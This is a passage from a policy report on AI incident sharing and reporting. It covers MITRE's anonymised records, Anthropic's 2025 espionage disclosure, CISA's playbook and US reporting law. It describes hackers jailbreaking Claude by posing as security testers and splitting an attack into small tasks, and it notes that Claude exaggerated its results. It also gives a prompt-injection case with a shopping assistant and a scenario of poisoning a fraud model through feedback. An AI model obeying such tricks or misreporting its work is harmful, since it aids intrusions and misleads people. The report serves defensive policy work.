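Liaghati told IT Brew that anonymisation lets organisations share incidents without worrying about their reputations. How well it protects them depends on how many organisations fit the anonymised description. Hundreds of banks could be the source of a record about "a European bank" with a poisoned fraud detector, but there may be only five or six candidates for "a frontier developer" whose unreleased model somebody tried to steal, and one more detail, such as the month or the type of hardware, might identify the developer.

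The scheme's own members are best able to guess who submitted an anonymised report, because they work in the industry, know each other's products and may have noticed an outage when the incident happened. The public list of partners could also help them. It includes one hospital company, HCA Healthcare, so members who received an anonymised report from a hospital might suspect HCA. They could easily be wrong, because any hospital may submit a report, and HCA would then suffer for another company's incident.

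Technical evidence also makes anonymisation harder. *A SoK for SoCs* (2026) describes an experiment on sharing threat information in which researchers re-enacted five real intrusions from published accounts. They gave the test data machine names, internal network domains and service accounts that could be traced to an original identity, as such names often can be in practice. Deleting a company's name from the top of a report does little if every computer in the logs is named after the company. MITRE can remove these names too, but someone has to find them all first.

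Trend charts have a similar weakness when numbers are small. Readers learn little about any one incident from a chart of 40 prompt injections in a quarter, but a chart with a single theft of a frontier model shows them that the theft happened, and perhaps who the victim was.

MITRE could make the records vaguer, for example by giving a year instead of a date. This works well for a bank, because the lesson about purchased data doesn't depend on which bank learned it, but it works badly for a frontier developer. If the flaw is in a particular model, naming the model identifies the developer. Omitting the name removes most of the warning's value, because companies that built products on the model need to know which one it is.

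Anonymisation protects the submitter but not other companies involved in the incident. If a retailer reports that its shopping assistant followed hidden instructions, MITRE can name the underlying model without exposing the retailer, since thousands of businesses may use it. But the model's developer then appears in a report that it did not write and may not have seen. Coordinated vulnerability disclosure would address this by notifying the developer before publication.

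Anonymity therefore gives reasonable protection to most of the companies that have joined so far, but little to the developers whose incidents could affect the most people. A frontier developer would probably be better protected by an agreement on who may receive the information and what they may do with it than by the removal of its name. Even such an agreement would not be a safe harbour, because a regulator that learned of the incident another way could still act on it.

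### Databases built from press reports

Public databases avoid the problem of anonymity because they mostly record incidents that are already public. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025) names three that researchers often cite: the AI Incident Database, a monitor run by the OECD, and a repository called AIAAIC. AIAAIC defines an incident as an event that "becomes public", which excludes anything a company has kept secret.

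These databases are much larger than ATLAS. The AI Incident Database, whose editors review each submission, held 6,173 reports by May 2026. The OECD's monitor is mostly automated and was adding about 330 reports a month in 2025, according to Anti-Corruption Report's *From CEO Deepfakes to AI Slop, AI Incident Tracking Ramps Up*.

Tay, a Microsoft chatbot from 2016, shows how the two approaches differ. Tay learned from its conversations, and users fed it coordinated abuse until Microsoft withdrew it within about a day. The AI Incident Database classifies the case by the racist and antisemitic posts that resulted, while ATLAS classifies it as data poisoning, with users as the attackers. The AI Incident Database entry is more useful to someone studying harm to the public, and the ATLAS case study is more useful to an engineer about to release a product that learns from its users.

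In a talk listed in NIST's *Speakers, Presenters, Panelists* (2026), Violet Turri of Carnegie Mellon University criticised current records for relying on second-hand accounts and including too little detail about the systems involved. Journalists are also far more likely to hear about an offensive chatbot, which any user can see, than about a stolen model, which may leave no trace outside the company that lost it.

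McGregor (2026), in *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports*, argues that companies find it commercially simpler to cooperate on attacks than on accidents. McGregor, who runs the AI Incident Database, points out that information about an accident can improve safety but can also support a claim that the product was defective. If that is right, companies will report attacks to MITRE's scheme more readily than accidents, even though it accepts both. When an agent breaks into a system without being told to, that is an accident from the operator's point of view, so the public may be more likely to learn of it from the company whose system it entered than from the operator.

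## Anthropic's 2025 espionage report and the dispute over technical detail

In November 2025 the US developer Anthropic announced that hackers had used its model, Claude, to break into other organisations, and that it believed the Chinese state was behind them. Anthropic had logs of the attacks but had not been broken into itself, so it could publish without admitting to a breach. Security researchers still complained that it had published too little for anyone to use or check.

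### From detection to publication

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a campaign that the company discovered in mid-September. The hackers targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and Anthropic confirmed that they broke into a handful. They told Claude that they worked for security firms and were testing defences, and they split the attack into small tasks that looked harmless on their own. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps.

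During its ten-day investigation, Anthropic banned accounts as it found them, notified affected organisations "as appropriate" and coordinated with authorities. It did not name the authorities or say whether they or the victims were told first. "As appropriate" also leaves unclear whether Anthropic warned all 30 targets or only those the hackers had breached.

Anthropic later gave Congress a little more detail. On 26 November, the House Committee on Homeland Security (2025) wrote to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to request testimony. Logan Graham, who leads the company's Frontier Red Team, appeared on 17 December. In his statement, included in the hearing record *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape* (House Committee on Homeland Security, 2026), Graham said that Anthropic caught the campaign within two weeks of the first confirmed offensive activity and shared technical indicators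 with partners, including other frontier developers with which it has threat-sharing agreements.

Anthropic disclosed the campaign publicly on 13 November, about two months after detecting it and seven weeks after the ten-day investigation. It did not explain the delay in its report. Better explanations than secrecy are that victims needed time to remove the intruders and that a careful report takes time to write. Avoiding alerting the hackers can't explain much of the delay, because they would have noticed when their accounts stopped working.

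### The missing indicators

The public report is 13 pages long and follows the campaign through six phases, from choosing targets to documenting the results. Two examples compare how long Claude and the human operators worked. In one, Claude spent one to four hours finding a flaw, writing an exploit and using it, while a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the attack. Anthropic also admitted that Claude often exaggerated to the hackers, for instance by claiming to have working passwords when it didn't.

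The report does not name any victims or any of the open-source hacking tools the group used, and it does not reproduce any of the prompts that deceived Claude. It drew the most criticism for omitting indicators of compromise.

Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, wrote that defenders could already detect the techniques involved and that the report gave them nothing to act on, according to CyberScoop's *China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*. Another specialist, who goes by djnn, said a threat report normally includes domain names, file fingerprints, the attackers' network addresses and tools, a mapping to MITRE's ATT&CK techniques, and recommendations. The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* quotes djnn's complaint that Anthropic provided none of these markers and that little of its account could be verified.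 The Stack also cites an October 2025 report in which the security company Volexity described another group that used AI, which it linked to China, and published indicators.

Other doubts concerned who was responsible. SC Media noted that Anthropic had not explained how it attributed the campaign and that no government intelligence agency had publicly backed its conclusion. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, later gave CyberScoop some of the reasoning. He said the group's infrastructure and behaviour overlapped with earlier Chinese operations, and its targets suited China's Ministry of State Security. Its members mostly worked from nine to six, took weekends off and appeared to stop for a Chinese holiday. Klein said there was more evidence that he could not disclose.

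Beaumont and djnn mainly wanted indicators, which would help defenders. Jen Easterly, a former director of CISA, wanted prompts, code samples and examples of failure, to show which tasks AI had actually sped up. A list of network addresses would not have confirmed that Claude did 80 to 90% of the work; only Anthropic's logs could. Anthropic's web summary also contained a large error on the point the critics doubted. It claimed thousands of requests per second, which Anthropic corrected the day after publication to thousands of requests, often several per second.

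Klein told CyberScoop that Anthropic was sharing indicators "within private circles" and had not wanted to give them to the general public, but he did not say why. BleepingComputer, a security news site, asked for technical information and got no answer, according to the copy of its article in the AI Incident Database.

Anthropic had a reasonable case for withholding the prompts, because somebody could have tried them on another developer's model the same day. Its case for withholding every indicator is weaker. Anthropic could see only what the group did through Claude, and it found evidence that the hackers had passed their access to other teams, who might still have been inside victims' networks after the bans. An organisation without a sharing agreement had no way to search its old logs for signs of those teams. Some of the indicators would not have helped, since the group reached Claude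 through a disguised network that victims may never have seen, but Anthropic thought the rest were worth giving to its partners.

### Later threat reports

Anthropic's next major report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026), gives more technical detail. It covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, and several cases now have a section of indicators. For criminals linked to the ShinyHunters extortion group, these include where they sent stolen data, the identifiers of their Telegram groups and the network addresses they attacked from. For a Russian espionage group, Anthropic named the malware and linked the group to Midnight Blizzard, a name other researchers already use.

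It still describes most victims only by type, such as "a North African government technology authority". It also does not name a major security product in which Chinese-speaking hackers had found several previously unknown flaws, since naming it would tell other attackers where to look. Defenders can now compare many of Anthropic's findings with their own records, but the claims about what Claude did still depend on Anthropic's logs.

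Google also limited the detail it published about a previously unknown flaw. In May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described an exploit that Google believed criminals had developed with AI. It let someone who already had a user's password bypass two-factor authentication on a popular administration tool. Google privately told the tool's maker and worked with it to disrupt the planned attack. The report describes the type of coding error without naming the product, and it maps the techniques it covers to both ATLAS and ATT&CK.

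Google also has a middle level of access. iAfrica's *Google warns of rising AI use by state-backed hackers in late 2025* reports that registered users could obtain the indicators from an earlier edition. Registering is easier for a small company than entering a sharing agreement, though it probably also lets in some attackers.

OpenAI's recent reports deal largely with scams and propaganda. *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) includes case studies of romance scams and covert influence campaigns. *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (August 2026) names a supposed think tank, the International Burke Institute, and describes copied academic work on its website. *Disrupting AI-enabled "false front" operations*, published on 8 October, covers campaigns from Russia and Iran. The Russian campaign recruited people in Latin America who apparently did not know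 whom they were working for (Antoniuk, *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, 2026).

Propaganda is easier to document in public than a break-in. Anyone can visit a fake institute's website and search for the originals of articles it copied, but the victim and the AI company hold the evidence of a break-in in private logs. OpenAI can therefore name those involved in a propaganda campaign without exposing a victim's network.

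### Arguments for and against publishing detail

Technical detail helps defenders recognise an attack and lets outsiders test whether the reporting company has understood it. It also helps other developers fix weaknesses in their own safeguards. If hackers get past one developer's safeguards by posing as security testers, another developer can try the same trick on its own model before the hackers do. Graham told Congress that Anthropic was sharing its results with other frontier developers because all models were open to this kind of misuse.

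The 2025 case gives little evidence that attackers copied the published method, which is the most obvious danger of releasing technical detail. Anthropic wrote in September 2026 that the method it had described ten months earlier had since spread to every class of attacker it investigated, but this doesn't show that they learned it from the report. Free attack frameworks such as PentAGI offer many of the same capabilities, and researchers at New York University had built a similar system for ransomware before Anthropic published.

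There is better evidence that attackers use detailed reports of specific vulnerabilities. Google saw hackers experimenting with an add-on for Claude that draws on 85,000 vulnerability cases collected by the Chinese platform WooYun between 2010 and 2016. Such tools may make decade-old reports useful to attackers who would not have read through them all themselves. Another group, APT45, sent thousands of prompts to analyse published vulnerabilities and test exploits for them. Anthropic found that one extortionist appeared to be collecting bug reports from the disclosure platform HackerOne to prepare attacks on particular companies.

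Trade secrets are a weaker reason to withhold technical details, though some also matter for security. Graham disclosed that Anthropic looks for misuse with classifiers (models that flag suspicious requests) and YARA rules, which search for known patterns. Publishing the rules would show hackers what to avoid, but disclosing that they exist reveals very little.

A breached company may need time to remove the intruder, tell its customers and meet its legal duties before anyone else names it. Investigators may also be watching a server the attackers still use, and will lose it if a blog post publishes its address. For similar reasons, some laws let an authority delay passing on a report it has received. These are mostly reasons to wait or to leave out names, and hardly any of them justify keeping an incident from the cyber authority.

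Indicators also become less useful with delay. The Russian group in Anthropic's 2026 report used AI agents to check whether security products could recognise its malware. When one did, the agents rewrote the malware until it was no longer detected. A file fingerprint published two months late may match nothing the group still uses, although it can help a victim discover an old infection. This is a reason to send indicators quickly to people who can use them, even if the public account comes later.

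### Evidence from software vulnerabilities

Nobody has measured what happens after AI companies publish threat reports, so the nearest evidence comes from ordinary software. Researchers there have broadly found, with some complications, that publishing flaws makes vendors fix them faster but also brings more attacks.

In *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (2010), Arora, Krishnan and colleagues combined records from CERT, a US centre that coordinates disclosure, and SecurityFocus, a public source of vulnerability information. They estimated that disclosure made a vendor nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment. Vendors also responded faster to severe flaws, and open-source vendors were faster than closed-source ones. Flaws were not randomly assigned to early publication, so some of the difference may reflect which flaws became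 public.

*Before We Knew It* (Bilge and Dumitraş, 2012) searched records of files downloaded on 11 million computers for malicious files that had appeared before the flaw they exploited became public. It found 18 such flaws, which attackers had used in secret for an average of 312 days. After disclosure, the volume of attacks rose by a factor of up to 100,000. The study covers only flaws that somebody was already exploiting. Its findings support both camps, because secrecy had left victims exposed for most of a year and publication then brought far more attacks.

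Patches can reveal flaws too. Arora, Nandkumar and Telang (2006), in *Does Information Security Attack Frequency Increase with Vulnerability Disclosure?*, compared attacks on secret flaws, published flaws without a patch and published flaws with one. Flaws with a patch attracted the most attacks on average. When a vendor patched a previously unknown flaw, attacks jumped and then gradually declined, probably because attackers compare the old code with the new to see what changed, then target users who have not updated.

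*Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* (Mitra and Ransbotham, 2015) comes closest to the choice Anthropic faced, because it compares security flaws made public immediately with flaws disclosed first to a limited group. Immediate publication led to earlier attacks on more targets, but the total volume of attacks was about the same. Telling a limited group first therefore gave defenders more time, which helps only if they use it.

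Many defenders are slow to fix known flaws. Michael Coates, an investor and former security chief who testified alongside Graham, cited Verizon's 2025 figures on breaches. Organisations fully fixed only about 54% of the flaws in their network edge devices, such as firewalls, and took a median of 32 days. For flaws on CISA's list of those known to be exploited, mass exploitation can begin in a median of five days. The two medians cover different sets of flaws, but the gap is wide enough to matter, and AI is likely to speed up attackers before it speeds up defenders.

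These results apply only partly to AI incidents. They support coordinated vulnerability disclosure and telling users to act quickly once a patch is out, but they don't help with a model weakness that no patch can remove. None of the four studies measured the release of indicators, which is what Anthropic's critics asked for. Since indicators are of little use to other attackers, the rise in attacks is a poor argument against publishing them.

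### A worked example: the poisoned fraud detector

Suppose a payments company uses a model to block fraud. Its app asks customers about unusual purchases ("Was this you?"), and the company retrains the model every night on their answers. Criminals open 300 accounts. For six weeks they buy cheap gift cards late at night and confirm every purchase as genuine, and the model learns to treat such purchases as safe. The criminals then buy expensive gift cards in the same way with stolen card details, and the model lets them through.

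An analyst notices that customers are disputing payments the model had scored as very safe. The company stops the nightly retraining and restores a version of the model from before the attack. It also finds that the feedback software, which it bought from a supplier and which other companies also use, gives a day-old account as much influence as a ten-year-old one.

The table shows what the company might send to each audience.

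| Item | Cyber authority | Trusted peers | Public | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How the poisoning worked | Full account | Full account | Generalised: criminals gave false feedback | The general lesson helps other operators, while the exact steps would help imitators |
| Purchases the model learned to trust | Exact pattern | Exact pattern | Removed | Peers can look for it, but a criminal could use it against any model with the same blind spot |
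| Criminals' accounts and addresses | All of them | Addresses kept, account names removed | Delayed until the police agree | Peers can block the addresses, but the names may belong to victims of identity theft |
| Poisoned feedback records | A sample, with codes for names | Invented records showing the same pattern | Removed | The records may include genuine customers' spending |
| Model design and blocking threshold | Type of model; threshold only if needed | Type of model | Removed | The threshold would help criminals stay just below it |
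| How staff noticed | Kept | Kept | Kept | Any operator can run the same check |
| Weakness in the supplier's software | Supplier and flaw named | Advice to limit new accounts' influence; supplier's name delayed | Delayed until a fix or an agreed deadline | The supplier needs time to protect its other customers |
| Losses and customers affected | Exact figures | A range | Total, after affected customers have heard | Customers should not learn of their losses from the news |

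The company should tell the authority before its table is complete. On the first day it may know only that the model is approving fraud and that somebody has tampered with the feedback, but that is enough for a first report. The authority may already have heard something similar from another payments firm. The company should also preserve the original records and the poisoned model.

The company should tell its peers within a day or two, because the same criminals may be training the peers' models too. The hardest decision is who should receive the purchase pattern. Criminals could use it as instructions for fraud, but a vague warning about "unusual retail purchases" would be almost useless to another company's analysts. The company could send the pattern under TLP:AMBER+STRICT to fraud teams it knows.

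The company can wait to explain the incident publicly until the restored model is working and the supplier has released a fix. It can then say that criminals poisoned its model through customer feedback, that a rise in disputes exposed them, and that it now gives new accounts less weight in training. Another operator could act on this without learning how to repeat the fraud.

The supplier should hear about the flaw as early as the authority does. Only the supplier has a list of everyone who uses the software, including small firms that belong to no sharing group. It can tell them to switch off automatic retraining while it writes the fix, and it does not have to reveal whose model the criminals poisoned.

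## CISA's voluntary playbook and the US critical infrastructure reporting rule

Anthropic did not say which authorities it told about the 2025 espionage campaign. In the US, the obvious authority for a cyber incident is CISA, which asks companies to report attacks on AI systems but cannot yet require them to. Only federal civilian agencies currently have to report incidents to CISA, according to *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026). A 2022 law will require reports from a large part of the private sector, but not until CISA finishes the detailed rule.

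### The playbook and the exercises behind it

The AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook, which CISA released in January 2025, was developed from two exercises in 2024. CISA held the first in June at a Microsoft office in Reston, Virginia, where more than 50 experts from government and industry spent four hours practising how to share information and respond together to a simulated incident involving an AI system. About 150 specialists, some from other countries, contributed to the playbook and took part in the two exercises, according to Information Security Media Group, a publisher of security news.

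CISA's playbook is mainly for members of the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC), a partnership through which CISA plans and coordinates cyber defence with companies and other governments. CISA urges them to share information "early and often", because the root cause of a security problem in an AI system can be hard to find. A company doesn't have to be sure of its facts before sharing them. CISA also wants to hear about attempted attacks and suspicious activity, so the playbook covers some near misses that the UK's 2018 regulations leave out.

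The playbook does not cover AI safety, by which CISA means risks to human life, health, property or the environment. If someone poisons a model that ranks hospital patients by urgency, the playbook covers reporting the poisoning to CISA, but the hospital has to handle the danger to patients under its own procedures. It is less clear whether the playbook covers an AI agent that breaks into a system without being told to, because that is partly a safety failure. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), which is separate voluntary advice, covers such cases.

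### What CISA asks for

JCDC members report by email, and non-members can use the same address. CISA also has an encrypted web form, though a member who uses it should email a JCDC representative as well. The same checklist covers both incidents and vulnerabilities. The table applies it to the retailer whose shopping assistant gave away a discount code after reading hidden text on a web page.

| Part of the checklist | What CISA asks | What the retailer might send |
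|---|---|---|
| Description | Whether this is an incident, an attempt or a vulnerability, and how sure the sender is | A confirmed incident that its own staff saw |
| Detection | How the attack began, when, and any indicators of compromise | The web page's address and the time the assistant read it |
| Vulnerabilities | Flaws that attackers are exploiting or that worry the sender | The assistant follows instructions in pages it reads |
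| AI artefacts and systems | The model's name, version, developer and training data; any agent platforms and connected software | The model's name and version, and the shopping software built on it |
| Users and victims | Who suffered harm, how many and how badly; which outside systems the model could reach | A trivial loss, with a note that other shops use the same model |
| Broader impact | Whether the attacker moved further; effects on suppliers or critical infrastructure | None known |
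| Mitigations | What the sender has done, such as going back to an earlier model | The assistant no longer reads outside pages |
| Attacker | Identity, if known; methods, in the terms of ATT&CK and ATLAS | Unknown; prompt injection |
| Technical data | The malicious prompt and the model's response | The hidden text and the reply that contained the code |

CISA accepts incomplete reports, which is sensible because a retailer that rents a model knows almost nothing about its training data, and only the developer could complete that part of the report. The retailer can name the developer, and CISA can then ask the developer about the data.

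The malicious prompt is probably the most useful item on the list, and also the most dangerous to share. CISA asks senders to submit unpublished exploits through a separate vulnerability page because they are sensitive, and the retailer would do better to send the prompt that way than by email.

### From report to advisory

After sorting a report, CISA staff check the information, combine it with what others have sent and remove identifying details. In the retailer's case, they might find that two other shops had reported the same hidden text, which would be evidence that the retailer's trivial loss was part of a campaign.

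CISA could then warn the model's developer, look for other victims and notify them, and work with partners against the website that carries the text. Staff may take several of these steps at once. They can also write an advisory. The sender's TLP label helps determine whether the advisory goes to a few companies, other governments or everyone. The playbook imposes no requirements on anyone, including CISA, so a company that sends a report is not guaranteed an answer.

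In November 2026 CISA also revised its general web form for cyber incidents. The form now includes questions about whether the incident involved malware, social engineering, hacking techniques or an insider, and uses ATT&CK terms for what the intruder did. Mascellino reports that Chris Butera, a senior CISA official, explained the change by saying that "one organization's detection is another's protection". The new questions suit a case like ShadowRay, where the attackers came in through the software around the models, better than a case of a poisoned model, because MITRE lists attacks on models themselves in ATLAS rather than ATT&CK.

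### Legal protection for companies that share

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which has the same initials as the agency CISA, sets some limits on what the government can do with information it receives from companies. The Act lets companies share "cyber threat indicators" and "defensive measures" with the government for a cybersecurity purpose, whatever other laws say. Sharing them does not waive legal privilege, regulators cannot use them for enforcement, and the public cannot obtain them through freedom of information requests. A company that shares them through the official channel of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), the agency's parent department, is also protected from lawsuits over the sharing.

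This is firmer than the protection in Britain, where victims have only the NCSC's promise not to pass their details to regulators without consent. But CISA explains that the US Act protects information about AI only if it counts as an indicator or a defensive measure. An indicator is, broadly, information that describes or identifies a threat, such as an attacker's address or a way of exploiting a flaw. A defensive measure is a means of detecting or blocking a threat.

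The Act's protection probably covers the retailer's hidden text, but not a description of a model's training data or the number of customers affected, although the checklist includes both. A company that completes the whole checklist may therefore send some of the information without that protection.

The Act's protection also covers only the sharing of information, not the conduct being reported. If a developer tells CISA that its agent entered a stranger's server, the server's owner can still sue over the break-in. The Act is useful to victims and to companies such as Anthropic that have seen an attack on somebody else, but it isn't a safe harbour for a company reporting its own conduct.

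The Protected Critical Infrastructure Information (PCII) programme offers a second protection, which can keep voluntary reports to CISA from disclosure. It rests on a separate law from 2002, so it continues when the 2015 Act expires. It covers information about critical infrastructure, the systems a country cannot easily do without, such as power and water. A power company could probably use it if someone poisoned its forecasting model, but a company that only makes chatbots would have a weaker claim.

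### An Act that keeps expiring

Congress gave the 2015 Act an expiry date and has struggled to agree on a new one. The Act lapsed briefly during the 2025 government shutdown (The IT Nerd, 2026, *Congress temporarily extends CISA 2015 through December*) and has since depended on short extensions. One of these, in September 2026, moved the expiry to 11 December (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*). On 8 December, the House introduced another spending bill, which would extend the Act until 19 March 2027.

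Reports differ on how many times the cyber information-sharing law has lapsed. *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (Bureaucracy Times, 2026) reports two lapses, while *Major cyber info-sharing law would get a brief reprieve* (Matishak, 2026) refers to "a handful" in two years.

The Trump administration has repeatedly asked for a renewal of the Act lasting several years, and banks, utilities and other industries want one through 2035 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*). The main obstacle has been Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate committee responsible and insists that any long-term renewal include a provision on speech (Roll Call, 2026, *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate*). Paul is due to give up the chair in 2027, when the Democrats take control,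 which may make a longer renewal easier.

Industry groups and federal officials have warned that a lapse could discourage companies from sharing. Doc McConnell of Finite State, a security company, told The IT Nerd that short renewals are also "counterproductive". Setting up a sharing arrangement takes lawyers and engineers some time, and few companies will bother if the legal basis may expire before they finish.

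### The 2022 reporting law

Congress chose mandatory reporting in the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA), which became law in March 2022. Covered organisations will have to tell CISA about a qualifying incident within 72 hours of reasonably believing that it happened, and about a ransom payment within 24 hours of making it. Congress left CISA to decide which organisations and incidents the requirements cover.

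In April 2024, CISA proposed a rule that would cover organisations in 16 critical infrastructure sectors if they are too big to count as small businesses. It would also cover some organisations of any size, such as hospitals, communications providers and certain defence contractors. Frank Balonis of the security company Kiteworks estimates that the rule would cover about 316,000 organisations, including some 72,000 defence contractors and subcontractors (Poireault, 2026, *US: Critical Infrastructure Braces for Sweeping New Cyber Reporting Rules*).

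Organisations covered by the rule would have to keep logs, messages and other evidence about a reported incident for two years. If CISA suspected that an organisation was hiding an incident, it could issue a subpoena and refer the matter to the Department of Justice if the organisation refused to comply. Federal contractors could also lose government work.

The law exempts compliant organisations' reports from freedom of information requests and bars authorities from using them as evidence in enforcement actions. Balonis points out that these protections do not cover the underlying incident, or answers that CISA has to obtain by subpoena. A regulator that finds the same facts in the company's own logs can still use them. The protections give companies a reason to report promptly, but they offer limited reassurance to a company whose own mistake caused the incident.

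### AI developers and cloud providers

Information technology is one of the 16 sectors, so the proposed rule would cover large cloud providers. It would probably cover the largest AI developers too, because they sell software and online services and are well above the size threshold. But they would be covered as technology companies, since the US had not made AI its own critical infrastructure sector by August 2026. *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* (Johnson, 2026) describes a report that called for this change, with CISA as the lead agency for protecting models and data centres. Designation would also give developers access to federal services and a better claim to the PCII programme.

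Under the proposed rule, even a covered developer would have to report only "substantial" incidents, such as a serious loss of confidentiality or a disruption to business. The theft of a frontier developer's unreleased model would very likely qualify. A bank might have to report a poisoned fraud detector, depending on how much fraud got through. The incident with the retailer's discount code would fall well short of the threshold.

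The duty also covers only incidents that the organisation itself suffered. In the 2025 espionage campaign, any covered victims would have had to report, but Anthropic, which had the best evidence, would not. If a developer's agent breaks into a hospital, the hospital would report the intrusion, possibly without knowing that an AI agent was responsible. This law would not require the developer to report, although AI laws in California, New York and Illinois have their own reporting duties.

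### Delays and objections

CISA had not issued the final rule by 10 November 2026. It had missed the legal deadline of October 2025 and then a target of May 2026. On 1 October 2026 it sent a draft, which is not public, to the White House for review. Such reviews have often taken only a few weeks, according to the law firm Wiley's *Last Call for Public Comment on DHS Cyber Incident Reporting Rules* (2026), but this one was still pending after almost six.

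Companies that commented on the 2024 proposal objected to its breadth, the work it would require and its overlap with other reporting rules. Wiley advises companies that still object to press the White House on these points, as well as on the deadlines, the contents of reports and the record-keeping requirements.

The complaint about overlap is the most convincing. Defence contractors already report cyber incidents to the Department of Defense, and a second rule could make them describe the same attack twice, in different formats, while they are still responding to it. The 2022 law set up a council, chaired by DHS, to align federal reporting rules. In September 2026 the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, said that "a lot of attention" had gone into fitting the final rule around existing requirements, according to Federal News Network's *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize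 incident reporting* (2026). Nobody outside government can check this until the rule's text is public.

Narrowing the rule's scope would be riskier for AI incident reporting. CISA could satisfy many critics by limiting the technology sector to companies that directly support other infrastructure. The rule would then still cover the big cloud providers, but it might exclude an AI developer whose model thousands of covered companies use.

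### The planned AI sharing centre

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 proposed an AI information sharing and analysis centre (AI-ISAC) to distribute intelligence about threats to AI across critical infrastructure. Cybersecurity Dive reported that the plan assigned DHS to create and run the centre, with help from the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the Office of the National Cyber Director.

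In February 2026 Nick Andersen, then CISA's head of cybersecurity, described an "ongoing policy dialogue" with industry and could not give a completion date, according to Nextgov/FCW's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026). He said the government wanted to "get that relationship right". The AI information-sharing centre does not appear to have opened since.

IT-ISAC's *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information*, from the technology sector's centre, welcomed the plan's interest in sharing but argued for using the existing centres rather than creating a separate one for AI. For most attacks this seems right. A bank with a poisoned fraud detector mainly needs to warn other banks, and the financial sector's centre already reaches them. But a flaw in a widely used model affects banks, hospitals and power companies at once, and no single sector's centre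 would see the whole pattern. An AI-ISAC could help there, as long as the existing centres passed on what they heard.

### NIST's workshop on AI incidents

The same plan led NIST to hold a workshop on managing AI incidents on 14 May 2026, with more than 400 participants. It covered attacks on AI systems as well as harm from misuse, malfunction and unintended actions. In November, NIST published its report on the workshop, Internal Report 8621. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) summarises it; "SI" stands for "super intelligence", the term US agencies now use for AI.

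The summary only briefly covers information sharing, which NIST lists as an area for future work. The other areas are collecting evidence and settling who is responsible for what when one company develops a model, another deploys it and a third uses it. In the shopping assistant's case, neither the retailer nor the model's developer has a clear duty to tell the other or CISA. NIST also intends to update the incident response guide by Nelson and colleagues and to consider new resources for model developers.

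In its slides for the workshop, the Frontier Model Forum distinguished information sharing, a continuing exchange in several directions meant for learning and prevention, from incident reporting, a formal notice to a designated authority. The playbook asks companies to do both, by sharing trends and early assessments in the normal course of business and submitting a structured report when something goes wrong. A company could share many trends and assessments without reporting its own worst incident.

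NIST's *AI Incident Management* slides describe a plan to split its work into two parts. The first will update cybersecurity practice for attacks on AI, and the second will make recommendations on misuse and malfunction, with a focus on national security and public safety. An incident in which an AI agent breaks into another company's network could fall under either part. NIST will need to specify which guidance the agent's operator should follow, because otherwise the operator may follow neither.

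### How well voluntary sharing has worked

CISA has not said how many AI incidents companies have reported under the playbook, and most of the indirect evidence is discouraging. Participation in CISA's wider threat-sharing efforts was falling steeply before the playbook appeared, and one explanation was that the agency had no strategy for recruiting members. Information Security Media Group reported that CISA's advisory committee called in June 2024 for an overhaul of the JCDC, the body that runs the playbook.

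The government itself seems to think it receives too few reports. In November 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, reported that several experts saw insufficient data sharing as a key challenge for defenders who use AI. GAO's *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) lists better threat sharing as a policy option. That month President Trump's AI task force discussed how to encourage banks, energy companies and emergency services to report AI-powered attacks, according to EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026). Geller (2026) reported on 8 December, in *White House pushes regulators to boost voluntary cybersecurity information sharing*, that officials feared they knew too little about mounting threats.

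Some sharing happens privately, as Anthropic's did in 2025, and other companies may also have shared information without announcing it. But reporting hackers who misused a product is easier than reporting the loss of one's own model, so it is weak evidence of what a company would do if it lost its own model.

CISA's staff shortages make matters worse. Geller (2026) reported in *CISA is on the verge of filling hundreds of critical vacancies* that in September 2026 the agency was preparing to hire about 250 people to rebuild core teams. With that many vacancies, it will struggle to analyse reports and reply to the companies that sent them, and a company that hears nothing has little reason to send another. CISA was also missing from public discussion of the White House's AI task force. Experts told Geller (2026), in *As the White House touts its AI task force*, that without CISA the task force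 could have trouble working with infrastructure operators. Funding affects the legal protection more directly, because Congress has been renewing the 2015 Act through the same stopgap bills that keep the government open.

The US has not given voluntary sharing stable legal protection or a fully staffed agency to receive the reports, so its experience does not show that voluntary sharing cannot work. The 2022 law would fix neither problem. If the final rule resembles the proposal, some 316,000 organisations will report to an agency that is still rebuilding. Without more analysts, CISA could receive many more reports but issue few more warnings.

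## Cyber laws with deadlines in hours in India and the European Union

US companies are still waiting for the detailed rule under the 2022 reporting law, while India's CERT-In ordered organisations on 28 April 2022 to report cyber incidents within six hours. The order took effect 60 days later. The European Union allows 24 hours for a first warning and 72 hours for a fuller report. Since September 2026 it has applied these limits to software makers as well as to hospitals, power companies and other important services. The Indian and EU rules already cover many attacks on AI, though they were not mainly about it.

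### CERT-In's six-hour rule

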